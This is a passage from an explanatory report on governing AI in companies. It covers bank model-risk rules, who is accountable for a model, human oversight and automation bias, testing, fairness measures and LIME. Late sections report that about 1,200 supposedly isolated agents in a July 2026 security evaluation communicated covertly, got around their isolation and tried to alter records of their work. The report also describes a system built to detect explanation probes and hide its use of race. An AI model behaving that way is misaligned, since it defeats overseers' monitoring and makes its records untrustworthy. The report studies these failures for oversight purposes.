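McKinsey's other case was a global bank that wanted to use machine learning for consumer credit and to see exactly how the model reached its decisions. The bank forbade the types of algorithm it considered too complex and opaque, rather than relying on tools that explain a complicated model afterwards. Cheatham and colleagues reported that the bank lost some predictive power, at an economic cost, but did not say how much it lost. In return, they reported, it gained staff confidence and models that were easier to check for bias.

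The invented loan figures show where such a cost comes from. Suppose the opaque model correctly gives two applicants a 4% and a 15% chance of default, while the simple model gives both 9.5%. A bank using the opaque model lends only to the first and expects to earn 360 dollars. A bank using the simple model lends to both, since 9.5% is just under the 10% cut-off, and expects to earn 360 dollars on the first and lose 300 on the second. The simple model's transparency therefore costs the bank 300 dollars on this pair. Whether it is worth that depends on how often such pairs occur and how much an undetected bias would have harmed the bank and its customers.

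This is one of the firmest controls in the literature. An auditor can verify it by checking what kind of model is running, without judging whether an explanation is good enough. It suited a bank choosing how to predict default, a task that a simpler method could still handle.

Both banks were used to being closely regulated and built their controls partly on risk departments they already had. Cheatham and colleagues thought companies without a central risk organisation could do the same with "robust risk-governance processes", but this nearly amounts to saying that they would first have to build what the banks started with.

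### Who should answer for it?

SR 11-7 made the business owner ultimately accountable for a model's use and performance. Companies outside banking had no such rule, and they had several other candidates for that role.

| Who answers | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Profits from the model and can change how staff use it | Has a reason to overlook flaws that bring in business |
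| Chief technology officer | Understands the system and can switch it off | May not see what its decisions do to customers |
| Central AI council | Applies one standard everywhere and can spot shared risks | Members may each assume that someone else has checked |
| Ethics board | Can ask whether the company should build the system at all | Often only advises, on cases that others bring to it |

A central council brings together people from legal, risk, technology and the business units. Microsoft's Aether committee, formed in 2017, was an early example, though its role was to advise the company's leadership. An ethics board is further from daily operations and may include outsiders. Google announced an outside advisory council in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after employees objected to one of its members.

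The regulators' three conditions for effective challenge (incentives, competence and influence) are a good way to compare these designs. Outsiders on an ethics board have the best incentives, since their pay does not depend on the product, but they usually have the least influence over it. A chief technology officer has competence and influence, but has less incentive to challenge a product they built.

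The business owner is the best person to hold accountable, because that person decides what the model is for and can stop acting on its scores. Owners can be accountable for a model even if they cannot explain it, as the head of consumer lending in KPMG's boardroom scene could not. They need a validator's report in plain language and a risk department that can restrict the model over their protest. A council is useful for setting the standard and keeping the inventory. If it also answers for every failure, the people running the models have less reason to look for trouble.

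None of these designs works if the body at the top cannot stop a launch, and evidence from inside companies suggests that this was common.

### Seeing, stopping and replacing a system

Every governance design assumed that the company could identify each system it used, stop it, and replace it. An owner cannot be accountable for a model that nobody has listed, and a fallback plan requires a working alternative.

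Models bought from vendors already put all three assumptions in doubt. Vendors add models to ordinary software, so an unnoticed update could leave a company's model inventory incomplete. Stopping such a model might mean switching off the software that contains it. A bank that turns off its fraud detector on a Friday evening needs another way to screen payments that night, and a plan to fall back on human reviewers won't work if the bank has let them go.

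SR 11-7 applied the same principles to purchased models as to models a bank built itself. Banks were to obtain evidence from the vendor about how the model was built, what tests it had passed and where it might fail. Since vendors often kept their code secret, the bank might have to test the model without it, for example by changing inputs slightly and watching the scores, or by comparing its output with another model's. The bank also had to track results on its own customers, keep as much knowledge as possible in-house and have a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew the product or went out of business.

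This advice was sensible, but its weakness was that it addressed banks rather than vendors. A large bank could refuse to buy from a vendor that would not explain its model, but a small one often had to take what was on sale. The small bank's "independent validation" then consisted partly of reading the vendor's own test results. The European bank in McKinsey's article used its governance framework to evaluate and monitor a fraud model rented as online software, but the article does not report how much the vendor disclosed.

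Outside banking, a company could at least write its demands into the contract. KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI*, a recent controls guide aligned with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, recommends service levels for AI vendors, documented controls on third-party components, and exit plans for moving a system to another provider. An exit plan is more realistic for a standard fraud score than for a product the company has rebuilt its work around.

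### Adapting the machinery to agents

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending a payment or changing a customer's record. A bank using a credit model can put its controls between the score and the decision, but with an agent there may be no gap in which to put them.

American regulators first dealt with this by leaving agents out of their guidance. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The Federal Reserve's revised *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge but softens much of the rest. It describes an inventory as "common industry practice" rather than something banks should maintain, and it drops both the yearly review of every model and the request for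 a contingency plan in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

The regulators' guidance on model risk covers predictive models, including those that use machine learning, but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, welcomed the removal of rules that did not fit large language models but objected that nothing had replaced them. It argued that examiners would still ask a bank how it challenged its AI agents, and that the bank would have to devise its own answer. By June, examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators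 Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. A recent executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the framework uses the new term without meaning machines that surpass people. The OCC (2026) proposes to rank systems by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to them and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may therefore rank as riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The April guidance had excluded most rules-based software from its definition of a model.

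The old steps survive in altered form. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a charter that now lists permissions: what the agent may do, what data and systems it can reach, who or what may set it to work, and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework still includes accountable executives, use-case owners, an inventory and approvals at set points in a system's life. For the more autonomous systems, a bank may also test in advance how it would detect a failure, contain it and suspend the agent. All of these measures are optional, because the framework creates no new duties for banks.

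Singapore had moved earlier, in January 2026, when it launched a framework for companies deploying agents. The framework built on the country's 2020 framework for AI, according to MDDI's ministry announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* likewise tells companies to set an agent's limits and permissions in its design. It also covers how to divide responsibility with outside parties, which older governance arrangements had struggled to do with vendors.

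The business guides have changed less. KPMG recommends an AI governance committee, a risk tier for each system at intake, and a matrix showing who is accountable for which action. A bank's risk manager would have recognised all three in 2011. But KPMG also asks for an inventory of use cases as well as systems, which makes sense now that one general-purpose model can draft letters in one department and screen complaints in another. It also recommends automatic mechanisms that halt unintended behaviour and alert a person, which suit an agent better than a monthly report would.

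*Governing the Machine*, a 2025 book by Ray Eitel-Porter, Paul Dongha and Miriam Vogel, has similar roots. Eitel-Porter used to head Accenture's responsible-AI practice, and Dongha directs responsible AI at the British bank NatWest. *New book urges stronger AI governance for business leaders* (Hipolito, 2025) lists the nine risk areas the book covers. They include fairness, explainability, security and accountability, which were also in the frameworks of 2019. Intellectual property, the workforce and the environment are on the list too. Hipolito also cites an estimate by the accounting firm EY that about three-quarters of companies use generative AI, but only a third have controls to manage its risks responsibly.

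The OCC's framework extends resilience planning to outside agents that reach a bank through its customer channels, for instance to move money on a customer's behalf. The bank did not choose these agents, has no development log for them and cannot retire them, but it can refuse them access if it can tell them apart from customers.

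## How were people meant to supervise the systems?

Giving a model an owner does not determine who reviews its individual decisions. The texts of 2017-2021 mostly addressed that question by describing a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and that output has an effect.

A human in the loop must approve, or can change, a system's output before it takes effect. A loan officer who signs every refusal is in the loop. A human on the loop watches the system act and can intervene. A loan officer in this role might follow the day's refusals on a screen and suspend the model if they suddenly doubled. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can override individual decisions, although somebody may still study the results at the end of the month.

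Uber's operator in Tempe was on the loop, with only seconds to intervene, while the doctors who saw the hospital algorithm's scores before choosing patients were in the loop. Neither arrangement helped much, so choosing between these forms of supervision was only part of the problem.

### Singapore's grid

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), offered the most explicit method for choosing how people should supervise an AI system. The method was part of a voluntary framework for companies deploying AI at scale, which the PDPC launched in January 2019 and revised a year later.

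The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) describes three forms of human oversight. A doctor who makes the final decision after AI suggests diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition is a human in the loop. The human is out of the loop when an airline lets software forecast demand and arrange its schedule. PDPC calls the middle form "human-over-the-loop". *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (greentfrapp, 2019) reports that in the first edition this meant partial control and the option to adjust parameters. The second edition added a supervisor who monitors the system and takes over when it fails.

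PDPC's example of the middle form is a driver using satellite navigation, but by PDPC's own definition this looks more like a human in the loop, because the driver makes every turn and the device only recommends a route.

To choose between the forms of oversight, a company defines the harm that a wrong decision could do, then rates the harm's probability and severity as high or low, which gives a grid of four boxes. PDPC worked through only one case, an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer can ignore it, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop. PDPC named no approach for the other boxes, so companies had to infer that severe and probable harm calls for a person in the loop.

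Severe but improbable harm is the difficult box in the grid, because the grid points towards more human attention where attention is hardest to keep up. Suppose each decision by one system has a one-in-ten chance of costing a customer 10 dollars, and each decision by another has a one-in-a-million chance of costing a customer a million dollars. The average loss per decision is a dollar for both, but the grid rightly separates them, since nobody ruined by the second system will care about the average. However, a reviewer of the second system would approve about a million sound decisions for each disastrous one, and few people can stay alert through that.

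PDPC added other considerations in a footnote: whether the harm is physical, whether the company can reverse it, and whether a human could take part at all. It considered a human in the loop unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles, however severe the harm. For safety-critical systems, it wanted a person to be able to take control, or at least have enough information to shut the system down safely.

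The company examples are more helpful than the grid. Grab, a ride-hailing company, told PDPC that it allocated over 5,000 trips a minute. If a person spent three minutes reviewing each one, Grab would need 15,000 reviewers working at all times. It left humans out of the loop partly for that reason and partly because a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone. Suade Labs, which sells software for regulatory reporting, kept a human in the loop because interpreting the results took legal knowledge and mistakes were expensive. For tuning the same model, it put a human over the loop, since some clients preferred false alarms to missed problems and others the reverse. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank also considered the grid and chose a human over the loop for its anti-money-laundering model.

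Grab's two reasons led to the same conclusion, but they can conflict. If a company has too many decisions to review and each could do serious harm, a person should be involved under the grid, but the footnote says that isn't possible. PDPC's best answer is elsewhere in the framework, where it advised companies to consider not using AI if the cost of using it ethically exceeded the benefit. PDPC's leaflet for businesses, *responsible ai made easy for organisations* (2020), left out most of these complications and based the level of human involvement on the severity and probability of harm.

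### The European version

The European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The first of the seven requirements was human agency and oversight. According to the summary in ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, companies could provide this oversight through human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command approaches.

The group's definitions differ from Singapore's. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought was "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. A human in command oversees the system's whole activity, including its wider effects on society, and can decide not to use it in a given situation.

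Human in command is the most valuable addition because it covers mistakes that people reviewing individual cases cannot correct, such as having the hospital algorithm predict cost instead of need.

The European group thought that the less oversight people could exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needed. PDPC had based the amount of oversight on the potential harm. The European rule is more useful to a company like Grab because it sets out what to do once people can no longer review each decision.

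### Trainers, explainers and sustainers

Business authors described supervision as a source of jobs. Wilson, Daugherty and Morini-Bianzino predicted three new kinds of work in *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2017), drawing on an Accenture study of more than 1,000 large companies already using or testing AI. People in these jobs would keep the work of machines "fair, transparent, and auditable".

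Trainers teach a system how to perform. Yahoo's engineers, for instance, had an algorithm that could detect sarcasm on social media at least 80% of the time, and the start-up Koko was training digital assistants to respond with sympathy. Explainers act as intermediaries between technical staff and business leaders. An explainer might use LIME, the tool that explains single decisions, to find which data led to a surprising result. Sustainers check that systems work as designed and deal with unintended consequences. They include ethics compliance managers, who might step in if a credit system were discriminating against people in certain areas.

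Daugherty and Wilson kept the three categories in *Human + Machine* and added a "machine relations manager" who would promote systems that performed well and demote those that did not.

Of the three roles, only sustainers do what a risk manager would call control. An auditor can check whether an ethics compliance manager examined a credit system and what changed afterwards. Explainers supply the information that this check depends on, but an explanation does not prevent harm by itself. Most trainers are building the product. Teaching a chatbot sympathy, for example, makes it more pleasant, and perhaps more persuasive, but does not make any identified risk less likely.

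Daugherty and Wilson's article was about jobs and dealt with control only incidentally. In a later interview, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Revisiting the Jobs Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, they said that their original research had only hinted at responsible AI and that it had since become much more important. Accenture later pressed NIST to include a human in the loop in its framework.

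The philosopher Samir Chopra objected that machines could take over these jobs too. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates?*, Chopra argued from the example of LIME that if software can explain a decision, better software could also identify the data responsible, leaving the analyst with nothing to do. This was a reasonable forecast about employment, and PDPC itself suggested automatic monitoring to "scale human oversight". It is a weaker objection to the sustainers' role in control, because even if a company automates the search for unfair refusals, somebody must still answer for what it does about them.

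### What a supervisor was supposed to have

All of these arrangements relied on the supervisor having four things, which the texts seldom listed together.

**Better judgement than the system.** This is the strangest of the four, because companies often bought a model because they believed it predicted better than their staff. It makes sense only for particular cases. A loan officer may be worse than the model at estimating default across a thousand applicants but still know why one of them missed two payments. If the officer has no extra information, overruling the model will usually make the decision worse.

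PDPC wanted the system to give the person enough information to supervise it, by showing which factors it had used and how much weight each carried. This helps a doctor who can also examine the patient, but a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and its explanation has little to check them against.

**Enough time.** Grab considered time explicitly. Many texts recommended human review without saying how many cases a reviewer would handle in a day.

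PDPC describes the human in the loop as having "full control", but an employee has much less control if they must justify every override to a manager and never have to justify an approval.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company's model makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 400 of them wrong. Human reviewers check the 500 cases the model is least certain about, which include 160 of the errors. They correct 70% of those, or 112, leaving 288 errors. At three minutes a case, the review takes 25 hours a day, enough work for a little over three full-time employees.

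If E is the number of errors, c the share of them that reaches a reviewer and d the share of those that the reviewer corrects, then

errors remaining = E × (1 − c × d)

Here c is 160/400, or 40%, and d is 70%. Their product is 28%, so a review process that sounds thorough still misses almost three-quarters of the errors. The table shows what happens when the company changes one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | Errors fixed | Errors remaining | Hours a day |
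|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 112 | 288 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct every error they see | 160 | 240 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct only 40% | 64 | 336 | 25 |
| 500 cases chosen at random | 14 | 386 | 25 |
| Review of all 10,000 cases | 280 | 120 | 500 |

Reviewing the cases where the model is uncertain finds eight times as many errors as reviewing a random sample of the same size. But it misses the 240 errors that the model makes with high confidence. Reviewers never see these cases, so training them better would not help. The missed errors probably include the kind that caused the most concern in the literature. For example, a model that has learned from biased data to mark down women's résumés may do so with high confidence.

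The figures overstate the benefit of review because they don't count correct decisions that reviewers overturn. The queue also holds 340 cases that the model got right. If reviewers overturn 5% of those, they add 17 errors, and the net gain falls from 112 to 95.

### What people do when a machine advises them

Human supervision depends on reviewers correcting the system's errors, and experiments suggest that they often correct only a small share. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than it deserves. People with this bias miss problems that the system didn't flag and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

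Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that a usually reliable computer aid made people worse at monitoring instruments in a simulated flight task when the aid failed. When it didn't point out an event, people using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people working without an aid. When it recommended something wrong, people followed it in about 65% of cases, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

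*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites this experiment alongside two later findings. In 2020, researchers found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Stevenson (2018) found that when Kentucky gave judges a tool for rating defendants, they adjusted to its recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. The judges had the opposite problem from the people in the flight task. Reviewers may follow a model too readily or start ignoring it, and a company that counts only approvals won't know whether they had good reasons for doing either.

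How far do such results carry over to people doing their own jobs? *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had to judge such things as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks that matched their real work. Three other studies with experts on realistic tasks found some bias, but much weaker evidence of it. (The survey's groups of positive studies add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

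This is good news for hospitals, but it seems less reassuring for the invented company, whose reviewers look much like the online workers. They have three minutes per case, no personal stake in the outcome and a constant queue.

More recent experiments have tried to improve the person's judgment. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with an AI's recommendation, in cases that varied the prisoner's sex, race and record and how biased the AI was. As the title reports, explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. The study measured automation bias roughly, by how often participants agreed with the AI. A participant who accepts 90% of the recommendations from a system that is right 90% of the time may be an excellent judge or may not be reading the cases. Researchers have to measure agreement with the wrong recommendations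 separately to tell the difference.

Another difficulty is that people conversing with the system can look for support for what they already think. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined this in two studies of people overseeing an AI's answers. The work was part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check.

### Rules that require a human, and who takes the blame

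Meanwhile, governments were writing human review into law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that rely on facial recognition.

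Green found two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the supervising that the policies require. Second, the policies can let an agency adopt a faulty algorithm that it would otherwise have had to reject, on the ground that an official will catch the mistakes. The second flaw is more serious because adopting a faulty algorithm leaves people worse off than having no algorithm, while a useless check on its own only wastes money.

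The official also becomes the natural person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automation had made those mistakes easier. Case histories like these show how operators come to be blamed, but they can't establish how often it happens.

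The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits the pattern closely. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some of the blame, but Uber had chosen a design that depended on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a useful test that it calls tracing. Under this test, responsibility should lead back to a human who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer with three minutes and no power to change the model would seldom meet that condition, though the executive who set the time limit might.

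### The defence of human oversight

Defenders of human oversight reply that the failures come from poor arrangements that companies can improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. Employers partly control all three. In the invented company, human oversight also gives 112 people a day a correct decision they would not otherwise have had.

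A company can have reviewers record their own view before they see the model's. It can train them on past errors, including those the model made with high confidence. It can also add a few random cases to the review queue, because reviewers who see only uncertain cases will miss errors in the cases where the model was confident.

Measurement is the strongest part of the reply because it lets an auditor test whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose the company secretly adds 50 cases with known errors to the queue and the reviewers correct 35. Their estimated correction rate is 70%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. If the estimate falls to 40% the next quarter, something has gone wrong with the reviewers, their workload or their screens. Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents recommends auditing how effective human approvals are, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

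Green would require an agency to show in writing, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Both sides want evidence that review works, but they disagree about whether a system can be used before that evidence exists. Green has the better argument for decisions that people cannot easily reverse, such as jailing someone. For a food recommendation, a company can reasonably start using the system and measure as it goes.

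### The four assumptions applied to agents

Agents make all four assumptions harder to meet, because many of their actions take effect before anyone can review them. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, warned in January 2026 that agents also increase automation bias, because people come to trust a system that has performed reliably.

Whether people still have better judgement depends on the kind of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. Its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a logistic curve, the same kind of formula as in the loan model, to predict the agent's chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form,

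P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would put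 the 27-hour estimate anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

On coding and optimization tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested, so a supervisor of that work can no longer assume better judgement. People keep an advantage where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the new evaluations that models designed useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Even there the gap is closing, as the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. For now this suggests leaving the checkable parts of an agent's work to automatic tests and having people judge whether the task was worth doing and whether the result serves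 its purpose.

The time needed for review is a worse problem. A time horizon describes how long a task would take a person, and the agent may finish much sooner. If checking a 27-hour task properly takes a tenth of that time, a reviewer needs 2.7 hours and gets through fewer than three tasks in an eight-hour day, whereas the invented company's reviewers get through 160 cases. If tasks become ten times longer and checking time grows in proportion, one task will take more than three working days to review. IMDA, the Singapore agency that wrote the 2026 framework, accepted that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale".

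An incident in July 2026 tested the assumption about information. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked another company. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

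A reviewer who examined one agent at a time, as a loan officer examines one application, could easily have missed what the group was doing. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work, which any such reviewer would rely on. Three outside investigators later needed six days at OpenAI, spread over several weeks, to understand the episode, and they concentrated on one week of activity. An evaluation of hacking skills invites agents to probe their surroundings, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent that handles invoices would do anything similar. But it does show that supervisors can lack the relevant information even when each agent leaves a record.

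People need to exercise authority earlier with agents than with a credit model, because a bank can reverse a wrongful refusal the next morning but may never recover a payment that an agent has sent. MDDI proposes defining significant checkpoints at which the agent needs human approval. This puts a person back in the loop for a few consequential actions, such as paying a new supplier, and leaves the rest to limits on the agent's access and to automatic monitoring. With so few actions to approve, a company can give the approver half an hour and the underlying documents. The approver can stop a payment only if the agent has no other way to make it, and in the July incident the agents got around the isolation that was supposed to keep them apart.

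## How were the systems to be tested and monitored?

Testing lets a company examine thousands of a model's decisions before the model affects any customer, whereas a reviewer sees one decision at a time, after the company already relies on the model. Sokalski and colleagues called evaluation a "key step" and wanted companies to check each model against KPMG's four trust anchors. They described this as knowing what questions to ask and which indicators to look for, but they set no pass marks. Engineers and researchers, many of them at Google, supplied most of the detailed methods.

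### Accuracy on unseen data

The most basic test uses past cases that the developers did not use to train the model. A bank with a million old loans might train on 800,000 and hold back 200,000. A flexible model can partly memorise its training loans. Testing it on the held-out loans reveals this, because memorising some loans does not help it predict the outcomes of others.

A single accuracy figure can be misleading. If 10% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the defaulters. Credit modellers therefore usually measure how well a model ranks people by risk. One common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

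The invented bank lends whenever the estimated chance of default is below 10%, so it needs accurate estimates as well as a good ranking of applicants. Suppose a group of applicants all score 5%, but 12% of them default. The bank expects to earn 300 dollars per loan on average but instead loses 120, even if the model ranks people well. A calibration check would reveal the error by comparing predicted default rates with actual ones.

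Held-out data cannot reveal a fault they share with the training data. A bank knows how a loan turned out only if it made the loan, so its test reveals little about the kind of people it used to refuse. A hiring model that has learned recruiters' prejudices will look accurate when tested on other choices by the same recruiters.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, the company deliberately changes the conditions. It might blank out a field, lower every applicant's income by a fifth or feed in applicants from a region missing from the training data. Cathy O'Neil, quoted by KPMG, wanted to know that an algorithm's results "did not depend on small changes in starting assumptions".

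D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the best evidence for stress tests in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained several versions of the same model, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The versions did almost equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed much more on stress tests, such as eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. Held-out accuracy therefore gives a company little basis for predicting how each version will behave when conditions change.

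Stress tests are limited to the conditions someone thinks to include. A bank in 2019 might have tested its loan model against a sharp rise in unemployment, but it would probably not have included the conditions of 2020, when unemployment soared and many borrowers stayed in good standing because lenders and governments had let them pause payments.

### Fairness tests

The simplest fairness test compares how often a model favours each group. If a bank approves 30% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, then

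ratio = 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67

Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion set the usual threshold at four-fifths, or 0.80. A lower ratio generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer may have to show that its selection method is job-related. Developers of fairness software borrowed the threshold for other decisions, including loans. The bank in this example would need to approve 36% of the first group to reach 0.80.

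The ratio is easy to calculate and quickly reveals a large disparity. It does not reveal the cause, which might be a biased model, a real difference in ability to repay or a branch that advertises to different people. It also ignores sample size. With 20 applicants in each group, the bank has approved six from one and nine from the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 in each, the same gap in approval rates is about ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

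The result also depends on which outcome is measured. If a bank approves 90% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.91 and the bank passes comfortably, even though it refuses the first group ten times as often as the second.

A company can also compare error rates, but two reasonable ideas of fairness conflict when it does. Suppose the model flags 60% of future defaulters in each of two groups, half of the people it flags in each group do default, and the groups differ only in their default rates.

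| Per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | 10 | 20 |
| Defaulters flagged | 6 | 12 |
| Good payers flagged | 6 | 12 |
| Share of good payers flagged | 6.7% | 15% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a reliable borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged by mistake. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when default rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise the meaning of a flag and both kinds of error. The same conflict arose when ProPublica investigated a bail algorithm. ProPublica pointed to unequal errors, and the algorithm's maker replied that its scores were equally predictive for both races. Testing can't determine which kind of fairness matters for a company's decision, so the company has to choose.

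Measuring fairness was also difficult in practice because American lenders generally could not ask applicants about their race for most loans other than mortgages. They often had to estimate it from surnames and addresses, which added errors to the fairness figures.

### How LIME explains one decision

The business texts often named LIME as a tool for explaining a model but did not say how it worked. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. The name is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that needs to be right only near the case in question:

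1. Take one applicant and generate many imaginary variants by changing some of the attributes.
2. Ask the original model to score each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few attributes, to those scores.
5. Present the weights in that formula as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

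Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z is a variant, f(z) is the original model's score, and π(z) measures how close the variant is to the applicant. A further condition limits how many attributes g may use.

This example uses the invented applicant with a 15% chance of default and considers only two attributes, the missed payments and the high debt. Removing either or both gives these scores.

| Missed payments | High debt | Model's score | Weight |
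|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 1 |
| No | Yes | 6% | 1/2 |
| Yes | No | 12% | 1/2 |
| No | No | 5% | 1/4 |

The best-fitting formula starts at 4.1% and adds 8.3 percentage points for missed payments and 2.3 for high debt. The bank can tell the applicant that missed payments counted most. With equal weights for all four variants, the figures would be 8 and 2, so the explanation depends slightly on the choice of weights, which has nothing to do with the applicant.

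Such explanations can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted it when they saw only its predictions, and three still did after LIME highlighted the snow. The sample was small and the fault was easy to see, but LIME is best at finding faults of this kind.

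Later work found the explanations less reliable than they look. With 100 attributes, LIME cannot try every combination, so it samples variants at random, and two runs on the same applicant can give different reasons. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) found that small changes to a case could alter its explanation considerably while barely changing the prediction, so two nearly identical applicants might get different reasons for the same refusal.

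*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit LIME. (SHAP is another popular explanation tool.) Many of LIME's variants are unlike any real person, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them. Their system judged real people by race but switched to a harmless attribute whenever the detector found a variant. LIME then reported the harmless attribute as the reason for the system's decisions.

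An ordinary bank has little reason to build such a thing, but a vendor might do so to pass a client's fairness review. An auditor should check a LIME explanation before relying on it, for instance by changing the attribute it names and seeing whether the model's actual score changes. The global bank in McKinsey's article avoided the problem by banning opaque models.

### Adversarial tests

An adversarial test looks for inputs that somebody could craft to get a wrong answer. In the logistic loan model, the weighted sum has to fall by about 0.46 to lower an applicant's estimated chance of default from 15% to just under 10%. If each month of loan length adds 0.1 to the sum, an applicant who asks for a loan five months shorter gets a score of 9.7% and is approved. The salespeople in Baer and Kamalnath's example found this weakness through experience, but a tester could have found it before launch.

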